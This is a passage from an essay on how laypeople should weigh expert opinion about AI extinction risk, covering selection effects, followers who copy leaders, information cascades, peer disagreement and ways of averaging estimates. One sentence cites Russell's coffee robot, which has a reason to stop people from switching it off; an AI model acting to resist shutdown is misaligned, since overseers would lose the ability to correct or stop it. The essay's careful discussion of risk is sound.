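On these figures, a chip executive's reassurance should hardly change a listener's estimate of the danger, because he would probably have given it even if the danger were large. His warning would be much more informative. Similarly, a safety researcher who says the danger is small should reassure a listener more than an executive who says the same.

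A speaker's sincerity also has a limited effect. Suppose well-informed people come to believe in D 60% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false, so that their belief has a likelihood ratio of 2. Even if a listener is sure that Coxon is sincere, his warning can't be better evidence than the belief behind it, so it raises a 5% probability of D only to about 9.5%. To justify a higher probability, the listener needs a reason to think that Coxon's beliefs are more reliable than that.

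These calculations don't apply to an argument that listeners can check themselves. Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whether a professor or a safety-software seller describes it. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, distrusts the people who started the extinction scare, but he agrees with a friend that the risks could still be real. He adds that if those people aren't reliable narrators, it is unclear who is.

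A speaker's motive is still a reason to look for what they have left out. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies may mainly fund research on drugs that already look promising. But a reader could check every line of a company's study and still be misled if the company had left its unfavourable studies unpublished. The easiest remedy is to listen to the speaker's opponents, who have a motive to supply the missing evidence.

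Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious than one person's financial interest, because outsiders find it harder to see. Members of a field that competes for money may exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and if they all do, they will confirm one another's claims. Both AI safety researchers and commercial AI developers could be suspected of this.

### How people come to join a group

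A group can agree about AI even if none of its members is biased or has learned anything. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young researchers are very worried about extinction, and that 30% of the worried and 2% of the others go into AI safety. The new field then has 60 worried members and 16 others, so 79% are worried, compared with 20% of the original group. The result would be the same whether or not the danger was real, because it depends only on who chose the job.

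*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, acknowledges that everyone interviewed already took the idea of AI as an existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Their answers can show what people with that view think should happen, but not how many experts share it.

Selection affects the companies too. Coxon left Anthropic in September. Alex Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking support part of the case for alarm, left Google DeepMind in June, and he wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. When worried people resign, the remaining staff look calmer on average even if nobody has changed their mind. The opinion of someone who changed their mind after joining a group is therefore better evidence than the opinion of someone who joined because they already agreed. This applies both to a safety researcher who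 becomes less worried and to a developer who becomes more worried, as long as something they learned about AI caused the change.

### Leaders and followers

Counting experts also goes wrong when they copy one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let X mean that one expert believes a hypothesis H, and Y that a second expert believes it. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

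P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H).

A blind follower always agrees with the guru, whether H is true or false, so the second fraction is 1/1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80% of the time when the guru is right and equally often when he is wrong, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

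Suppose a leader's opinion has a ratio of 3. It raises an estimate of 5% to about 14%, and a thousand followers who merely repeat it leave the estimate there. A second expert who reached the same opinion separately, also with a ratio of 3, would raise it to 32%. Someone who hears the leader's reasons and looks for objections falls between these cases. If this person ends up agreeing 90% of the time when H is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the second ratio is 1.5 and the estimate rises from 14% to 19%. So experts' agreement can still count as evidence after they have talked to one another, provided that they would often have noticed a mistake.

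Goldman concludes that the smaller side can deserve more trust if its members are more reliable or more independent. He would not tell a novice to believe creation scientists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creation scientists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. He contends that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. He also gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold.

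The choice of whom to follow is one way in which a follower can add evidence. Someone who knows nothing about surgery may still be good at recognising a careful surgeon. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable leader believes H 90% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false, and an unreliable one believes it half the time in either case. The leader's belief then has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Now suppose that a person who never studies H follows reliable leaders 80% of the time and unreliable ones 30% of the time. If this person follows the leader, the ratio for the two together is

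(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.435/0.115 ≈ 3.8.

The follower has added something without knowing anything about H. This is consistent with Goldman's formula, because such a follower is more likely to agree when the leader is right, but it means that fewer followers add nothing than the story of the guru suggests. However many people follow the leader, they can at most establish that the leader is reliable, which gives a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

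Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people act one after another and each sees what the earlier ones did. Suppose each person has a private clue about whether AI is dangerous, which is right two times in three, and follows it when the other evidence is balanced. If the first two people both say "dangerous", a third whose clue points to safety is outnumbered and sensibly says "dangerous" too. Everyone after that sensibly does the same, whatever their own clue. A hundred people may then agree, but their agreement rests on only the first two clues, which are both wrong one time in nine when the true answer is "safe".

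Independence can also mean seeing a problem differently from one's colleagues. Wright argues that experts who do this and experts who decide for themselves are both valuable because they widen the range of criticism, which makes a mistaken consensus less likely. He denies that anyone has proved mathematically that more autonomous experts are more reliable. On his account, agreement among a virologist, an economist and an alignment researcher should count for more than agreement among three people from one laboratory.

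### Open letters and lists of names

Open letters are a poor way to count opinions, because people sign a text that someone else wrote, often after seeing who else has signed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement signed by people at several of the main Western AI laboratories, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatures from rival companies are more informative than the same number from one company, since rivals have fewer reasons to please one another. But researchers in this small industry move between employers, as Coxon did, and a junior employee may find it easy to sign what the chief executive has signed.

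The wording limits what we can infer from the signatures. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could support such an effort as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. The same is true of another letter, which Mesazhi mentions, in which more than 100 people who work in AI asked for outside evaluators "meaningfully independent" of the companies, since a sceptic who worries only about hacking could sign it.

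Zeteo published a list of "9 AI experts" who warn that AI could kill everyone very soon. Many of the statements were replies to Coxon or to Hubinger's reply to him, and Zeteo's staff chose which ones to include. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the nine, wrote that he didn't know what probability to give "literal extinction", though he thought AI could go badly in several ways. The list shows that others shared Coxon's concern, but not that nine people investigated the question separately and reached the same result.

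A list of sceptics needs the same scrutiny. The doubters the BBC quoted were answering a journalist who was looking for doubt, and several people who deny the danger repeat LeCun's points. Anyone counting the opinions in a group can ask how each member reached theirs and whether that member has ever disagreed with the group's best-known figure.

### Moving towards an opponent or standing firm

Philosophers have also asked what experts themselves should do when they disagree. They usually discuss peers, meaning people with the same evidence who have no reason to think one of them judges it better. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and consider the other's answer about as likely as their own.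 Adam Elga defends a similar rule, the equal weight view. A friend who says "but I have checked, and I'm right" is relying on the disputed calculation, and the other friend can say the same.

Thomas Kelly (2010) gives more weight to the original, or first-order, evidence. He treats the disagreement as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well each person has judged the first-order evidence, and he thinks both kinds count. If the evidence really supports a probability of 20%, and one peer says 20% while the other says 80%, the equal weight view tends to move both to the middle. Kelly objects that this treats the two peers as if they had judged the evidence equally well, when only one judged it correctly. A difficulty for his view is that each peer believes they are the one who did.

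Kelly agrees with Elga that the number of people on one side matters little unless their opinions are independent. Elga also limits his own rule. Two people who disagree about a single sum can recognise each other as peers from their records on past sums, but people in a moral or political dispute usually disagree about so many connected questions that each has reasons, from their own point of view, to think the other less reliable.

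The dispute over AI resembles the second case more than the restaurant bill. Sceptics and worried researchers disagree about how fast society changes, how much to trust theory and which historical comparisons are relevant, so neither side has to accept the other as a peer. This helps explain how they could argue for weeks and barely change their views without breaking even Elga's rule. It also makes the rule less useful, because the people who most need to reconsider can avoid it by denying that their opponents are peers.

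Kelly's advice is of little use to a layperson, who has no judgement of the technical evidence worth standing by, though he may be able to judge an argument well if he has followed it from beginning to end. How experts respond to each other's opinions also matters to him. If each expert has already moved towards the others, their published estimates will agree more than their separate judgements did, and a layperson who treats that agreement as further confirmation counts the same opinions twice. He learns more if experts report both what they thought before hearing from their colleagues and what they concluded afterwards.

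### Deferring to an ideal consensus

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, and Oliver Habryka, who has worked on the design of online discussion platforms, debated deference at a 2018 effective altruism conference. Lewis, who called himself a "modesty radical", thinks people should move their beliefs to an idealised expert consensus. They find this consensus by deciding which groups of experts are relevant and how much each group's opinion should count. A person's own impression of the arguments then counts no more than that of any equally well-informed person.

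Lewis starts from cases that hardly anyone disputes. If none of the neighbours has put the rubbish out, someone who thinks it is collection day is probably wrong. A reader surprised by a statement in a textbook is more likely to have misunderstood it than to have found an error. Lewis sees no reason to drop this modesty about politics or religion, although people often do. Under his approach, a layperson who finds Yudkowsky's or Huang's argument about AI convincing should give that feeling very little weight.

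Habryka accepted much of this in theory but thought people who tried to follow it would make mistakes. They first have to decide who the experts are. They also have to notice when they have become experts themselves, because the person who knows most about a narrow subject will decide badly if they defer to people who know less. If everyone forms opinions mainly from other people's opinions, the group becomes vulnerable to cascades, as in a market panic.

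Lewis conceded that the first problem is hard, and his example from religion fits AI closely. Most people in the world believe in God. People with higher IQs are less likely to believe, and philosophers mostly don't. But philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on the question, mostly do, at least in the United States. They may believe because they have studied the arguments, or they may have chosen the subject because they already believed. Lewis saw a risk that people will keep changing whom they count as experts until they get the answer they wanted.

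People weighing opinions on AI risk may be tempted to favour the groups whose answers they prefer. Leaders in AI safety gave a median risk of 25%, authors at AI conferences 10% and superforecasters 0.38%, although they were not all answering the same question. Choosing the groups and their weights before seeing their answers gives some protection against this bias, though most people who care about the subject have already heard them.

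The two men also disagreed about how far general skill in reasoning can replace knowledge of a subject. Habryka had much confidence in generalists, and thought he might trust a superforecaster who had spent a week on cold fusion over an average physicist. He also described how Open Philanthropy had asked specialists about various risks and been told "very high" by people who could not say whether they meant 50% or 70%. Lewis replied that being good at chess does not make someone good at poker, and that he knew of no clear evidence that training in avoiding biases makes people better at their jobs.

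The 2022 tournament gives Habryka limited support, because its superforecasters were as accurate as the experts overall but less accurate on AI progress. Lewis's advice to follow whoever has the better record therefore favors different groups on different parts of the extinction claim, and nobody has a record on the later parts.

Habryka's objections are mostly about careless deference, and Lewis's ideal avoids them because an ideal consensus would correct for copying and selection. But making those corrections requires knowing a great deal about the field. For an ordinary listener, the ideal works better as a check on overconfidence than as a way to arrive at a number.

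### Combining 20% and 0.12%

A listener who defers to more than one group still has to combine their answers. After the eight weeks of argument in 2023, the median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The simple average is

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.06%.

Another common method averages on a scale of ratios. It converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean, and converts the result back:

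√(0.25 × 0.0012014) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%.

The two results differ by a factor of about six because the methods measure distance differently. On the ordinary percentage scale, 0.12% is nearly zero, so the average is about half of the higher figure. On the scale of odds, the concerned group's figure is about 208 times the sceptics', and the geometric mean is 14.4 times as high as one and 14.4 times lower than the other. Changing the inputs makes the difference clearer:

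| Concerned | Sceptics | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 0.0012% | 10.0% | 0.17% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

If the sceptics lower their estimate from 0.12% to 0.0012%, the simple average hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls by a factor of ten. Anyone who uses the geometric mean is therefore assuming that the sceptics mean something different by the two figures, which is doubtful if they are not used to such small probabilities. One extreme answer can also determine the geometric mean. If Prakash Narayanan's "literally zero" is included, the result is zero whatever anyone else thinks.

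The simple average is correct for a listener who thinks that one of the two groups has the right probability, with a 50% chance that it is either one. The geometric mean suits a listener who thinks that both groups' odds are wrong by some factor and are as likely to be too high as too low. The simple average is therefore better if either the concerned group or the sceptics have misjudged the whole problem. The geometric mean is better if both have the right general picture but have multiplied together slightly different guesses.

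The methods also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose both groups agree that some new evidence is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The concerned group moves to 71% and the sceptics to 1.2%, so the simple average becomes 36%. But a listener who averaged first and then applied the evidence to 10.06% would reach 53%. The answers differ because the evidence also supports the group that thought catastrophe more likely, so a listener who averages should then give that group more than half the weight. The geometric mean of the odds gives 14.8% in either order.

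Neither method accounts for copying. If ten people repeat the concerned group's figure and a listener averages all twelve answers, the average rises from 10% to 18%; if they repeat the sceptics' figure instead, it falls to 1.8%. Goldman makes this objection to a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, in which everyone whose opinion has some value moves the average towards that opinion, including people who only repeat a leader.

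Giving the two groups equal weight is also an assumption. The simple average falls below 1% only if the concerned group gets less than 4.4% of the weight, while the geometric mean does so at any weight below about 40%. No choice of weights can bring either average above 20%, the concerned group's own estimate, so a person who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain can't have got that confidence by deferring to these two groups.
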